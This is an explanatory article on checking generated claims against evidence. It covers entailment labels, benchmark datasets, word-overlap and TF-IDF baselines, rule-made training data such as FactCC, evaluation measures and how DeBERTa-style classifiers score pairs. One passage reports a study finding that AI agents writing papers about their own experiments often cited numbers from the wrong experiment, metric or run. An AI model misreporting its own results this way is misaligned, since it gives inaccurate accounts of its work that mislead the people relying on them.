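# Entailment Classifiers and Learned Relation Models for Checking Generated Claims Against Evidence

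## The task: what evidence can do to a claim

Claim checking is a task in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. The task is to determine how one text, the evidence, bears on another, the claim. The claim is a statement whose support is in question, now often a sentence that a language model wrote. The evidence is the text used to check it, such as a web page, a company document, or the abstract of a medical paper. The evidence may support the claim, conflict with it, support only a narrower version of it, or leave it undecided.

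Generated claims need checking because language models can write fluent sentences that their sources do not support. In retrieval-augmented generation, a common design, a program first fetches documents and a language model then writes an answer from them. These systems produce too many answers for people to compare with the documents by hand, so the checking has to be automated. Many automatic checkers are classifiers, models that learn from labelled examples to choose one label from a short list.

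The following example is constructed. Neither the drug, tarovine, nor the trial exists.

> In a 12-week randomised trial, 240 adults with type 2 diabetes and high blood pressure took either tarovine or a placebo every day. Systolic blood pressure fell by an average of 12 mmHg with tarovine and 3 mmHg with placebo. Headaches were equally common in both groups.

Systolic pressure is the higher of the two numbers in a blood pressure reading. Suppose a language model, given this report, produces four claims.

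| Name | Claim | What the report does to it |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claim | In the trial, tarovine lowered systolic blood pressure more than placebo did. | Establishes it |
| Contradicted claim | In the trial, tarovine lowered systolic blood pressure less than placebo did. | Rules it out |
| Broad claim | Tarovine lowers systolic blood pressure in adults with high blood pressure. | Establishes it only for adults who also have type 2 diabetes |
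| Stroke claim | Tarovine reduces the risk of stroke. | Contains nothing about it |

These verdicts concern only the report. Tarovine might prevent strokes, and a larger trial might show this next year, but these three sentences would still not support the stroke claim. Conversely, if the trial's staff had mixed up the two groups' records, the supported claim would be false, but the report would still support it. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026), which compares two kinds of automatic checker, explicitly states the convention that a claim that is true but does not follow from the document counts as unsupported.

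Wadden, Lin and colleagues (2020) point out in *Fact or Fiction* that settling whether a scientific claim is true takes a systematic review by a team of experts. Annotators for their dataset, SciFact, therefore judged only whether one abstract supports or refutes one claim.

The task is older than the language models that now generate many of the claims. In 2005 PASCAL, a research network, ran the first Recognising Textual Entailment challenge. Sixteen groups entered systems, which had to decide for 800 pairs of short news texts whether the second text followed from the first. PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005) contains the data and results. The third challenge added an optional task in which systems also had to distinguish contradictions from pairs that were neither entailed nor contradictory. *Contradictions and Justifications* (Voorhees,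 2008) reports that contradictions made up only about 10% of that test set and that systems had trouble detecting them. The fourth challenge adopted the three-way scheme, according to Stanford NLP's *RTE3 pilot*. All these datasets were small. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced SNLI, whose 570,152 pairs built on photo captions were enough to train a neural network. Captions offer little about time, belief or possibility, so Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) introduced MultiNLI in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, with 433,000 pairs from ten genres of written and spoken English. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) extended the task to fact-checking with 185,445 claims, which annotators wrote by extracting statements from Wikipedia and altering them.

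### Entailment, contradiction and neutral

Researchers call the basic task natural language inference (NLI) and its two inputs the premise and the hypothesis. In claim checking, the evidence is the premise and the claim is the hypothesis. The premise entails the hypothesis when the hypothesis follows from it, so whether evidence entails a claim depends on what "follows" means.

In the strict logical sense, a premise entails a hypothesis if no possible situation makes the premise true and the hypothesis false. Some systems have tested exactly this. *A Logic-based Approach for Recognizing Textual Entailment Supported by Ontological Background Knowledge* (2013) describes one that turns both texts and background knowledge into logical formulas, then runs a theorem prover to check whether the hypothesis follows from the premise and background knowledge.

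The field's working definition is looser and depends on what readers would infer. *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* states that a text T entails a hypothesis H if, typically, "a human reading T would infer that H is most likely ...". A pair from the 2005 challenge shows the gap between the two standards. The text mentions a shootout at Guadalajara airport in May 1993 that killed Cardinal Posadas Ocampo, and the hypothesis is that he died in 1993. Strictly, he could have been badly wounded that May and died in 1994. The annotators still marked the pair as an entailment, because under their guidelines an inference had to be very probable but not certain. The guidelines also required every part of the hypothesis to follow from the text, so a single unsupported detail would rule out entailment.

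This looseness suits claim checking, since ordinary text almost never strictly proves anything. It also makes the label depend on the reader's background knowledge. A text saying that guerrillas killed a peasant entails that they killed a civilian only for a reader who knows that peasants are civilians. Datasets differ in which inferences they accept. Thorne and colleagues considered the claim "Shakira is Canadian" against a sentence that describes Shakira as a Colombian singer. Many readers would infer that the claim is false, but the annotators had instructions to answer "not enough information" because the sentence does not rule out her holding both citizenships.

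Williams and colleagues define the three NLI labels by what a true premise does to the hypothesis:

- *Entailment*: the hypothesis is necessarily true or appropriate whenever the premise is true.
- *Contradiction*: it is necessarily false or inappropriate whenever the premise is true.
- *Neutral*: neither condition applies.

To build SNLI, Bowman and colleagues gave crowdworkers photo captions and asked them to write, for each one, a description that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, the instructions gave animals being outdoors as an example of entailment, puppies chasing a stick as neutral, and pets sitting on a couch as a contradiction. An entailment classifier trained on these pairs of captions and descriptions learns to give each of the three labels a probability.

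Two sentences contradict each other only if they describe the same event. Bowman and colleagues discuss two sentences about a boat that sank, one placing the event in the Pacific and the other in the Atlantic. The pair is a contradiction if both sentences describe the same sinking, and neutral if they describe different boats. The contradicted claim about tarovine conflicts with the report only because "in the trial" ties it to that trial; a different trial could have had the opposite result.

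Entailment also has a direction. Killing a peasant entails killing a civilian, but a text about a dead civilian does not establish that the victim was a peasant. A similarity measure that gives the same score in either order cannot detect this difference. *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* (2026) accounts for direction by multiplying a similarity score by 0.6 when a term in the hypothesis is more specific than its match in the premise. It multiplies the score by 0.01 when matched terms contradict each other. Specificity is only a partial guide, however, because a statement about everyone in a group entails the same statement about a more specific subgroup. A finding about all adults with high blood pressure would cover those who also have diabetes. The tarovine report's finding is about only that smaller group, so it does not establish the broad claim about all adults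 with high blood pressure.

### The fact-checking labels, and what neutral hides

Fact-checking datasets use labels that resemble these three. FEVER has "supported" (entailment), "refuted" (contradiction) and "not enough information" (neutral), and SciFact's labels are nearly identical. In FEVER, Thorne and colleagues avoided "true" and "false" because they did not regard Wikipedia as the only source worth consulting. They see the main difference from NLI as being that a fact-checking system must first find the relevant sentences in a large collection, while an NLI system is given its premise.

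Many checkers reduce the three labels to two. *TRUE* (2022), a benchmark that pools several datasets, counts supported claims as consistent with the evidence and both refuted and neutral claims as inconsistent. This is reasonable if the only decision is whether to let a sentence through, but it gives the same label to the contradicted claim, which is wrong about the trial, and the stroke claim, which only lacks a source here.

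The neutral label covers different kinds of cases even before any merging. The stroke claim is neutral against a paper on knee surgery because the paper is unrelated. It is also neutral against the tarovine report, which is about the right drug but lacks the needed finding. The broad claim is neutral against that report too, although the report supports most of what a reader would take from the claim. A person would look for another document in the first two cases and rewrite the claim in the third, but couldn't tell from the label which response is right.

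The label "not enough information" is also ambiguous. According to the survey *Scientific Fact-Checking* (2023), in SciFact it means that none of the candidate abstracts contains suitable evidence. In some other datasets, it covers relevant evidence that itself concludes the science is unsettled. A classifier trained on one meaning and tested on the other will lose points because the definitions differ.

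FEVER shows how much the mixture matters. Its claims labelled "not enough information" came with no evidence text, so Thorne and colleagues had to create training pairs for them, using either a random Wikipedia sentence or a sentence from the page that best matched the claim. In a test with the correct evidence already selected, their better classifier reached 88.00% accuracy after training on random sentences and 80.82% after training on related ones. The order reversed when the system had to find its own evidence. When a verdict of supported or refuted also needed correct evidence to count, accuracy was 23.53% with random training sentences and 32.57% with related ones. The classifier trained only on irrelevant text for "not enough information" misclassified related but uninformative sentences as support or refutation. Unrelated text is the easy part of the neutral label, so a test that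 relies on it will overstate a checker's accuracy.

The two sets of labels do not correspond when the evidence is narrower than the claim. This is common. *SciFact-Open* (Wadden, Lo and colleagues, 2022) examined 206 pairs for such mismatches and found narrower evidence in 53 of them. It follows a convention from FEVER that counts evidence for a special case of a claim as support. The convention is sound for many FEVER claims, since if Barack Obama visited London, he visited the UK. But a result in diabetics does not prove a result in all adults. The broad claim about tarovine is therefore neutral by the NLI definition and supported by the SciFact-Open convention, so an entailment classifier that labels it neutral, as it was trained to, will be marked wrong on such data.

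### Baselines and measures

A score means little without a baseline to compare it with. The simplest baseline ignores the texts. Half of the pairs in the 2005 challenge were entailments, so answering "true" every time gave 50% accuracy. Most submitted systems scored between 50% and 60%. A small decision tree that used only word overlap, which its maker ran outside the competition, reached 56.8%. Only two of the runs that covered the whole test set did better, both with 58.6%, and several entries that used logical provers scored lower than the tree. The organisers remarked that more sophisticated systems did not consistently perform better.

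A trained-model baseline does the same job at a higher level. It has a fixed, simple set-up and is run on the same claims and evidence as the more elaborate checker and scored in the same way. The margin by which the elaborate checker beats it is an estimate of what the extra components add. If the elaborate checker cannot beat it, those components have shown no benefit on that data.

The apparent size of that margin depends on the measure. In a constructed test of 100 claims, the evidence supports 80 and does not support the other 20.

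| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 80 supported claims | 76 | 4 |
| 20 unsupported claims | 8 | 12 |

Precision is the share of accepted claims that are supported, and recall is the share of supported claims that the checker accepts. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either one is low. Each label has its own F1. For "unsupported", precision is the share of rejected claims that are unsupported, and recall is the share of unsupported claims that the checker rejects. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of two or more labels with equal weight, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. Balanced accuracy averages the share of supported claims accepted and the share of unsupported claims rejected. The false-verification rate is the share of unsupported claims that the checker accepts.

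| Measure | Calculation for the checker | Checker | Accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (76 + 12) / 100 | 88.0% | 80.0% |
| Precision, supported | 76 / 84 | 90.5% | 80.0% |
| Recall, supported | 76 / 80 | 95.0% | 100.0% |
| F1, supported | from the two rows above | 92.7% | 88.9% |
| F1, unsupported | precision 12 / 16, recall 12 / 20 | 66.7% | 0.0% |
| Macro-F1 | (92.7 + 66.7) / 2 | 79.7% | 44.4% |
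| Balanced accuracy | (95.0 + 60.0) / 2 | 77.5% | 50.0% |
| False-verification rate | 8 / 20 | 40.0% | 100.0% |

A rule that accepts every claim can get a respectable accuracy and F1 on the supported label. In 2005, always answering "true" gave an F1 of 0.67 on the entailed pairs, and no submitted system did significantly better. Such a rule scores poorly on macro-F1 and balanced accuracy.

Balanced accuracy can still hide how often a checker accepts unsupported claims, which is what a user most needs to know. A second checker that accepted 60 of the 80 supported claims and 4 of the 20 unsupported ones would also score 77.5%, but its false-verification rate would be 20%, half that of the first. Do Rosario and Atef argue that rejecting a good claim leads to a retry or a cautious note to the user, while accepting a bad one sends out an invented statement marked as verified. They therefore report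 the false-verification rate separately.

Balanced accuracy over several datasets also depends on how the datasets are combined. In the 495 claims that Do Rosario and Atef used, one dataset contributed 41 supported and 4 unsupported claims, and another contributed 7 supported and 38 unsupported. Pooling all the claims gave one model a balanced accuracy of 79.3%, while computing the figure for each dataset and then averaging gave 73.3% for the same answers. This six-point difference is larger than many published improvements, so two balanced accuracies are comparable only if both combine the datasets in the same way.

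## Rules based on surface cues and templates

The checkers that need the least computation rely on surface cues, such as shared words, a "not" or a differing number, which a program can detect without interpreting the text. Cue rules need little or no training data and always give the same answer to the same input. They are the simplest baselines for trained classifiers.

### Word overlap and negation words

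A simple rule of this kind works as follows.

1. Discard small grammatical words such as "in", "the" and "than", then compute the share of the claim's remaining distinct words that also occur in the evidence.
2. If the share is below a threshold, here 60%, answer "not established".
3. Otherwise, look for words that signal negation or contrast, such as "not", "never" and "unlike". If only one of the two texts contains such a word, answer "contradicted". If not, answer "supported".

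On the constructed tarovine report, the rule gets two of the four claims wrong.

| Claim | Claim words found in the report | Rule's verdict | Right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported claim | 6 of 8 (75%) | Supported | Yes |
| Contradicted claim | 6 of 8 (75%) | Supported | No |
| Broad claim | 6 of 7 (86%) | Supported | No |
| Stroke claim | 1 of 4 (25%) | Not established | Yes |

The contradicted claim passes because it reverses the finding with "less", which is not on the list of negation words. Adding "less" to the list would not help, because the sentence "In the trial, placebo lowered systolic blood pressure less than tarovine did" is faithful to the report and uses exactly the same words as the contradicted claim. Any rule that ignores word order must give both sentences the same verdict.

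The broad claim has the highest overlap. It omits the condition "type 2 diabetes", which the rule can't detect because it checks only the words in the claim. Changing the threshold can't fix this, since any threshold low enough to accept the supported claim also accepts the broad and contradicted ones.

The rule also rejects claims that the report supports. "Participants' upper reading dropped further on the drug than on the dummy pill" paraphrases the supported claim, but it shares no content word with the report, so the verdict is "not established". "Headaches were not more common with tarovine than with placebo" follows from the report, but the verdict is "contradicted" because the rule detects the "not" and doesn't determine its scope. The "not" denies a difference between the groups, as "equally common" does in the report.

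Many rules include a number check, which flags a claim if it contains a number that the evidence lacks. This catches "blood pressure fell by 20 mmHg with tarovine" but misses "blood pressure fell by 3 mmHg with tarovine", because the report does contain the number 3, as the figure for the placebo.

Larger tests show the same weaknesses. Ozturk and Aydiner (2026), in *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)*, scored 105 constructed claims by their overlap with the evidence. Contradicted claims averaged 0.890 and supported ones 0.780. A contradiction made by changing one number, date or name keeps nearly all the original words, while an accurate paraphrase changes many of them. They also tested whether the score ranked claims the evidence didn't address above claims it contradicted. The result was 0.008, where chance would be 0.5 and the pass mark was 0.65. Overlap detects whether two texts share a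 topic, so it gives high scores to claims that contradict evidence on the same topic.

When experts write the claims, supporting and refuting passages have almost the same word overlap with them. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured this overlap on SciFact as the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words across both texts. The overlap was 0.064 for supporting passages and 0.055 for refuting ones. An entailment classifier was far better at separating supported from unsupported claims on SciFact, with an AUC (the probability that a random supported claim scores higher than a random unsupported one) of 0.90.

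*Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) describes a refinement of the overlap measure that counts noun phrases, names and numbers separately and looks for each as an exact string in a video's transcript, title and description. The separate counts show which kind of detail is missing, but a name or number can still match when the claim gives it the wrong role. *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026), which evaluates biomedical claim checking, warns that overlap cannot distinguish a faithful paraphrase from an invented sentence that uses the same terminology. It uses overlap only to detect copied text, empty evidence and gross mismatches.

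### Word weights learned from examples

Instead of setting a threshold by hand, a designer can let a program learn which words matter. The usual method combines TF-IDF features with logistic regression. TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) gives each word in a text the weight

count in the text × log(N / n),

where N is the number of texts in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. Common words get weights near zero and rare ones get large weights. Logistic regression then learns one coefficient for each word and label. For a new text, it multiplies every word's weight by its coefficient, adds up the products for each label and converts the sums into probabilities.

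A model that adds up a separate weight for each word can record that a certain word is frequent in refuted claims, but it cannot represent that a number in the claim differs from a number in the evidence. Designers therefore write features for such comparisons by hand. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes a classifier for numerical claims that uses TF-IDF weights for words, word pairs and short character strings, and features for matching numbers and dates.

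A word-weight classifier can score well without using any evidence. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) trained one on claims alone and tested it on SciFact, AVeriTeC (real-world claims with web evidence) and CLIMATE-FEVER (climate claims paired with Wikipedia sentences).

| Dataset | Random guessing, macro-F1 | TF-IDF on the claim alone, macro-F1 |
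|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC | 23.3 | 37.1 |
| SciFact | 33.2 | 39.6 |
| CLIMATE-FEVER | 21.8 | 36.8 |

On a fourth dataset, of social-media claims about climate, the same classifier scored 59.5, while two leading fact-checking systems that searched for evidence scored 31.5 and 28.7. Their searches often returned poor evidence, and many of the labels could be predicted from the claims' wording. This result supports running a claim-only baseline on every dataset, because trained entailment classifiers can exploit the same cues.

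### The evidence-ledger study

Chen, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability*, compared cue-based baselines with a language model. A language-model agent fills in their evidence ledger, which lists, for each claim in a draft, the evidence, its relation to the claim, a confidence and a short reason. Claims that the evidence does not support go back to the author for review.

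The test set has 2,335 claims: 500 from AVeriTeC, 1,535 from CLIMATE-FEVER and 300 from SciFact. Chen and colleagues converted the original labels into four relations.

- *Supports* (900 claims): the evidence establishes the claim.
- *Contradicts* (622): the evidence conflicts with it.
- *Missing evidence* (621): the evidence does not establish it.
- *Mixed evidence* (192): the evidence supports one part and challenges another, or the pieces of evidence compete.

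The agent did not see the correct relations or the original evidence labels. The other methods were a baseline that always answered "supports", a lexical rule with tuned overlap and contradiction cues, and a TF-IDF classifier using the text of both the claim and the evidence. The last two columns below show the claims each method sent to the author, first among the 1,435 that needed review and then among the 900 supported ones.

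| Method | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Claims needing review, sent | Supported claims, sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "supports" | 0.385 | 0.139 | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) |
| Lexical rule | 0.367 | 0.291 | 941 (65.6%) | 417 (46.3%) |
| TF-IDF with logistic regression | 0.383 | 0.303 | 1,038 (72.3%) | 547 (60.8%) |
| Language-model agent | 0.676 | 0.601 | 1,270 (88.5%) | 295 (32.8%) |

TF-IDF, which Chen and colleagues describe as the best baseline, gets 895 answers right, compared with 900 for always answering "supports". The cue methods score better on macro-F1 because they predict all the labels.

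The review figures can be read as a two-way test of whether a checker accepts a claim. The agent's false-verification rate was 11.5%, against 27.7% for TF-IDF and 34.4% for the lexical rule. TF-IDF had a lower rate than the lexical rule largely because it sent back most claims of every kind. Its balanced accuracy on the two-way test was 55.8%, compared with 59.6% for the lexical rule, 77.9% for the agent and 50% for chance.

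The agent's accuracy was 0.844 on AVeriTeC, 0.853 on SciFact and 0.587 on CLIMATE-FEVER, where a broad claim often depends on several sentences together. Its F1 was 0.792 for contradictions, 0.725 for support, 0.599 for missing evidence and 0.289 for mixed evidence. It recognised only 44 of the 192 mixed cases, and 39% of its "mixed" answers were correct. The low score on mixed evidence may be partly due to the label, which combines AVeriTeC's claims that cherry-pick facts with CLIMATE-FEVER's claims on which the evidence sentences disagree.

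The study shows that cue rules fail on this data, but not how much of the gap a standard classifier would close, because Chen and colleagues ran no entailment classifier. Their baselines were also at a disadvantage. All 1,535 CLIMATE-FEVER claims were in the test set and made up two-thirds of it, so the lexical rule and the TF-IDF classifier apparently had no examples from that dataset to learn from. The agent may have had an advantage, because the datasets are public and their labels could have been in its underlying model's training data.

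Zhang (2026), in *Symbolic Augmentation Closes a Canonical-Equivalence Blind Spot in Neural Fact-Checkers*, tested rules, trained classifiers and general language models on the same 1,500 pairs of evidence and summary. The benchmark covers errors in numbers and units, and each system had to mark a summary as correct or name one of four kinds of error. A rule-based checker reached a macro-F1 of 0.537, a small classifier trained on the benchmark's own examples reached 0.899, and the best language model, Claude Opus 4.7, reached 0.973. The small classifier closed 83% of the gap between the rule-based checker and the language model, so comparing only those two could exaggerate the language model's advantage over cheaper methods.

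The choice of classifier matters just as much. MiniCheck, the best ready-made checker in Zhang's comparison, scored 0.295 on the five-label measure, well below the rule-based checker. Ready-made checkers mostly decide whether a text supports a claim and were never trained to name the error, which greatly lowers their scores on this measure. On the label "correct" alone, MiniCheck's F1 was 0.714, compared with 0.413 for the rule-based checker.

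### Templates for relations and for training data

A template is a fixed sentence pattern with slots, such as "[drug] lowers [measurement]", used to search evidence for a relation. This template would miss the relation in the tarovine report, where blood pressure "fell" with the drug. It would also match the end of "no trial has shown that tarovine lowers blood pressure", which does not assert the relation.

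Templates can instead generate hypotheses for an entailment classifier to score, so the text doesn't have to match the template's wording. *BMGQ* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to label the relation between two named things. It takes a sentence that mentions both as the premise and creates hypotheses by filling in patterns for six relations, such as "U causes V" and "U is part of V", in both directions. The classifier scores each hypothesis, and *BMGQ* chooses the relation in the highest-scoring one if its probability is high enough.

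However, a fixed list of patterns can force a method to choose one that doesn't fit. In one premise, Japan Airlines flew a plane decorated with a picture of the actor Shingo Katori. None of the six patterns describes this, but the method labeled Katori an attribute of the airline with a confidence of 0.92.

The most influential use of rules in this field was to make training data. In 2019 there was no large set of summaries labelled for factual errors, and human labelling was expensive. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues therefore used rules to create errors for training a classifier called FactCC, described in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019). They took random sentences from news articles as correct claims, and translated them into another language and back to get correct paraphrases. They then applied changes meant to make the claims false.

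| Rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Snow was predicted | Snow wasn't predicted |
| Number swap | the $12.6 million lien | the $3.45 million lien |
| Entity swap | coach Guy Luzon | coach Bordeaux |
| Pronoun swap | his estranged wife | your estranged wife |

The replacement names and numbers came from the same article. The procedure also duplicated or deleted random words so that the classifier would tolerate clumsy writing. It produced 1,003,355 examples, about half of them false, at almost no cost. Kryściński and colleagues used the examples to train BERT, a pretrained language model, to classify whether a single claim was consistent with a whole article.

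FactCC reached a balanced accuracy of 74.15% on 503 sentences written by summarization models. BERT trained on MultiNLI without the neutral pairs reached 51.51%, barely above chance, although people had written and labelled those pairs. MultiNLI's premises are short, while this task required the model to read a whole news article. For checking summaries, rule-generated training data that resembled the task was more useful than carefully made data from a different task.

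FactCC's other score, an F1 of 0.51, is less impressive. *Factual Error Correction for Abstractive Summaries Using Entity Retrieval* (2022) reports that the test set has 441 consistent sentences and 62 inconsistent ones. If the F1 is for the inconsistent sentences, the two scores together imply that FactCC caught 36 of the 62 and wrongly flagged 43 of the 441. More than half of its flags would then be wrong, and its false-verification rate would be 42%.

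The rules produced different errors from those that summarizers make. Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, trained several classifiers on data made with such rules. The classifiers scored over 90% on unseen rule-made errors, but between 72.3% and 76.7% on the real errors in FactCC's test set. On summaries of BBC articles from the XSum dataset, they scored between 50.9% and 53.6%, where guessing gives 50%.

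Goyal and Durrett then examined the errors by hand. On XSum, 60% of a leading summarizer's errors introduced information that was not in the article, while the swap rules only rearrange what the article contains. In FactCC's validation set, a separate group of labelled summaries, most errors came from compressing or merging sentences. One summary said two injured boys were in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were in hospital after a trip there. A classifier trained on 2,000 XSum summaries in which people had marked which words were wrong reached 78.7% on XSum but at most 55.9% on FactCC's test set, so even training on human labels from one kind of summary did not work well on another.

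Rules that detect errors are vulnerable to the same mismatch. Testing them on rule-made errors mostly measures whether the two sets of rules agree. Ozturk and Aydiner also built a detector that compares numbers, dates, names and negation. In a constructed test set, it caught 52 of 59 contradictions and wrongly flagged 3 of 26 supported claims. On answers from a live system, it caught 19 of the 59 that contained invented content and wrongly flagged 34 of the 137 clean ones.

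The FactCC rules also leave out errors made by deleting a condition, so none of them could turn the tarovine finding into the broad claim. Later training sets are more varied because language models write the examples.

### Where exact checks still work

Rules are still the better tool when the question is exact. If a claim puts words in quotation marks, a string search shows whether the source contains those words. Arithmetic can expose impossible figures. For example, the average of 20 whole-number answers has to be a multiple of 0.05, so a reported mean of 3.47 must be wrong. The GRIM test applies this reasoning to published papers. A related tool, statcheck, recomputed about 250,000 p-values from psychology papers and found at least one inconsistency in about half the papers.

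Rules can also convert units easily, using a table of units. Zhang rewrote correct summaries so that a quantity appeared in an equivalent unit, such as 368.15 K for 95 °C, and the trained classifier's accuracy dropped from 96.7% to 36.5%. Zhang then used such a rule to produce converted examples for training, which raised accuracy on the rewritten summaries to 98.2%. These examples worked well because conversion cannot change the label and the test used the same kind of rewriting.

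Checking whether a number belongs to the result a claim describes is harder. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani et al., 2026) studied papers that AI agents had written about their own experiments. In its hand-labelled sample, about four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, metric or run. A check that only searched the files for the value accepted 87–95% of these misattributed numbers.

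Their stricter rule first finds every entry in the result files that rounds to the reported number. It then compares C, the set of words around the number in the paper, with E, the set of words attached to the entry, such as its column heading and file name:

score = (words in both C and E) / (√(words in C or E) × √(words in C)).

Finally, it repeats the search with up to ten decoys, made by slightly changing the number's last digits. The rule certifies the number only if its best score is at least 0.12 and higher than every decoy's.

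Human annotators checked 85 numbers that the rule had certified and could trace 78 of them to the right result. However, the rule certified only about 23% of the numbers. Annotators could still trace 57% of the uncertified numbers in one sample and 72% in another, so a failure to certify does not indicate an error. A language model given the same evidence recovered more of the traceable numbers but accepted about three times as many misattributed ones. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend using both the rule and the model.

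Other designs split the work by type of question. *An Agentic Approach with Evidence-Grounded Verification for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning in Conversation* (2026) uses fixed rules to confirm that each piece of cited evidence exists and comes from a valid source, then an entailment classifier to judge whether the evidence supports the claim. On 56 hand-labelled pairs, the classifier and a much larger language model each matched the labels 84% of the time, and the classifier was kept because it was cheaper to run.

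## How an entailment classifier scores a pair, and the shortcuts it learns

An entailment classifier learns from labelled pairs which features matter. Most today are joint encoders, in which one neural network processes the evidence and the claim together and returns a probability for each of the three NLI labels. Developers often start with DeBERTa-v3, a pretrained model from Microsoft that turns text into vectors but does not generate text, and train it further on NLI data.

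### From two texts to three probabilities

Suppose the premise is the tarovine report and the hypothesis is the broad claim, "Tarovine lowers systolic blood pressure in adults with high blood pressure". The classifier processes the pair in six steps.

1. A tokeniser cuts both texts into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and joins them into one sequence. One marker stands at the start, a separator between the two texts and another separator at the end.
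2. The network looks up a vector for each token, which is a list of 768 numbers in the base-sized DeBERTa-v3.
3. Twelve layers update these vectors. In each layer, a mechanism called attention gives every token's vector a weighted mix of information from all the tokens in both texts.
4. The classifier takes the final vector at the start marker and passes it through a small extra layer. The result is the pooled vector h, which stands for the whole pair.
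5. A last layer computes z = Wh + b, where W and b are learned weights. This gives three numbers, called logits, one for each label.
6. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

The weight that token i gives to token j in step 3 is

exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d),

where q and k are vectors of length d that the layer computes from each token, and the sum runs over the whole sequence. DeBERTa adds terms that depend on how far apart the two tokens are. Because the sequence contains both texts, "adults" in the claim can draw directly on "type 2 diabetes" in the report.

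Softmax divides the exponential of each logit by the sum of all three exponentials. The calculation below uses constructed logits for the broad claim.

| Label | Logit z | exp(z) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 3.0 | 20.09 | 86.7% |
| Neutral | 1.0 | 2.72 | 11.7% |
| Contradiction | −1.0 | 0.37 | 1.6% |
| Sum | | 23.17 | 100% |

Adding 5 to all three logits would leave the probabilities unchanged, because only the differences between logits matter. The probabilities add up to 100% for any input, even a premise in a language the model has never encountered, so a high probability does not guarantee that the input made sense.

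The classifier in this example is wrong, since the broad claim is neutral by the NLI definition. During training, the cross-entropy loss measures such errors:

loss = −ln(probability of the correct label).

Here the loss is −ln 0.117 = 2.14. It would have been 0.14 if entailment had been the correct label. Training changes the network's weights to lower the average loss over all pairs. Each pair pushes each logit in proportion to the gap between that label's probability and its target, which is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. This pair would therefore push the entailment logit down in proportion to 0.867 and the neutral logit up in proportion to 0.883.

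This loss does not require the classifier to use the premise. If a word in the hypothesis predicts the label, the classifier can lower the loss just as well by relying on that word as by comparing the texts.

The method works with small models. Feng and Bikakis (2026), in *Learning Proposition-Level Links from Sentence-Level Supervision for Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, trained joint encoders with 33 million parameters on 30,000 pairs from each dataset. The encoders reached 85.2% accuracy on SNLI and about 80% on MultiNLI.

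### Why comparing embeddings is not enough

A design that needs less computation encodes each text separately into one vector (an embedding) and compares the two vectors, usually by cosine similarity, u · v / (|u||v|), which ranges from −1 to 1. Embeddings are useful for finding evidence because a system can compute them once for a million documents and store them, whereas a joint encoder has to process every new pair from scratch.

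They are much less useful for judging it. Encoders trained for similarity place texts on the same subject close together, so "Tarovine lowered blood pressure" and "Tarovine did not lower blood pressure" will both be close to the tarovine report, and a threshold that accepts one will usually accept the other.

A developer could train the encoder to give unrelated texts a similarity near 0, but not to give most contradictions a similarity near −1. For example, if k claims each give a different average fall in blood pressure, such as 5, 6 and 7 mmHg, any two of them contradict each other. The average cosine similarity between pairs of their vectors cannot be lower than −1/(k − 1), because otherwise the squared length of the sum of the normalised vectors would be negative. This limit is −1 for two claims but rises to −0.1 for eleven, which is almost the value for unrelated texts. Cosine similarity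 is also symmetric, so it cannot show which text entails the other.

Some classifiers feed the two separate embeddings into another network that predicts the NLI label. This network can learn the direction of entailment, but each embedding must still summarise its text without reference to the other. The report's vector would need to record both groups' results, the length of the trial, the headaches and the patients' diagnoses, in case a claim concerned any of them. Bowman and colleagues noted in 2015 that vector representations captured similarity well, but that it was less clear whether they could support the inferences NLI requires.

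### The training sets

Five datasets provide much of the training data for entailment classifiers.

| Dataset | Training pairs | How the hypotheses were made | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 550,152 | Crowdworkers wrote them for photo captions | Enough data for neural networks |
| MultiNLI | 392,702 | Crowdworkers wrote them for ten genres of text | Variety of style and subject |
| FEVER-NLI | about 203,000 | Annotators extracted and altered statements from Wikipedia | Factual claims with retrieved evidence |
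| ANLI | 162,865 | Crowdworkers tried to fool a classifier | Harder examples and longer premises |
| DocNLI | 942,314 | Programs converted other datasets | Whole documents as premises |

FEVER-NLI is FEVER converted into premise–hypothesis pairs. According to *DocNLI* (Yin, Radev and Xiong, 2021), the premises for supported and refuted claims contain the correct evidence mixed with other sentences, while those for "not enough information" claims contain the sentences that a fact-checking system selected. The neutral examples are therefore usually on topic.

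In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) built ANLI by having people compete against a classifier. A writer received a short passage and a target label, wrote a hypothesis and saw the classifier's probabilities. The writer kept trying until the classifier got the label wrong or the writer reached the limit of five tries in the first round and ten in later ones. Other people then checked whether the writer's label was right. After each round, the researchers trained a stronger classifier on the new data and started again. Writers needed an average of 3.4 tries per passage in the first round and 6.4 in each of the next two. The test sets contain only hypotheses that fooled the classifier and that the checkers confirmed.

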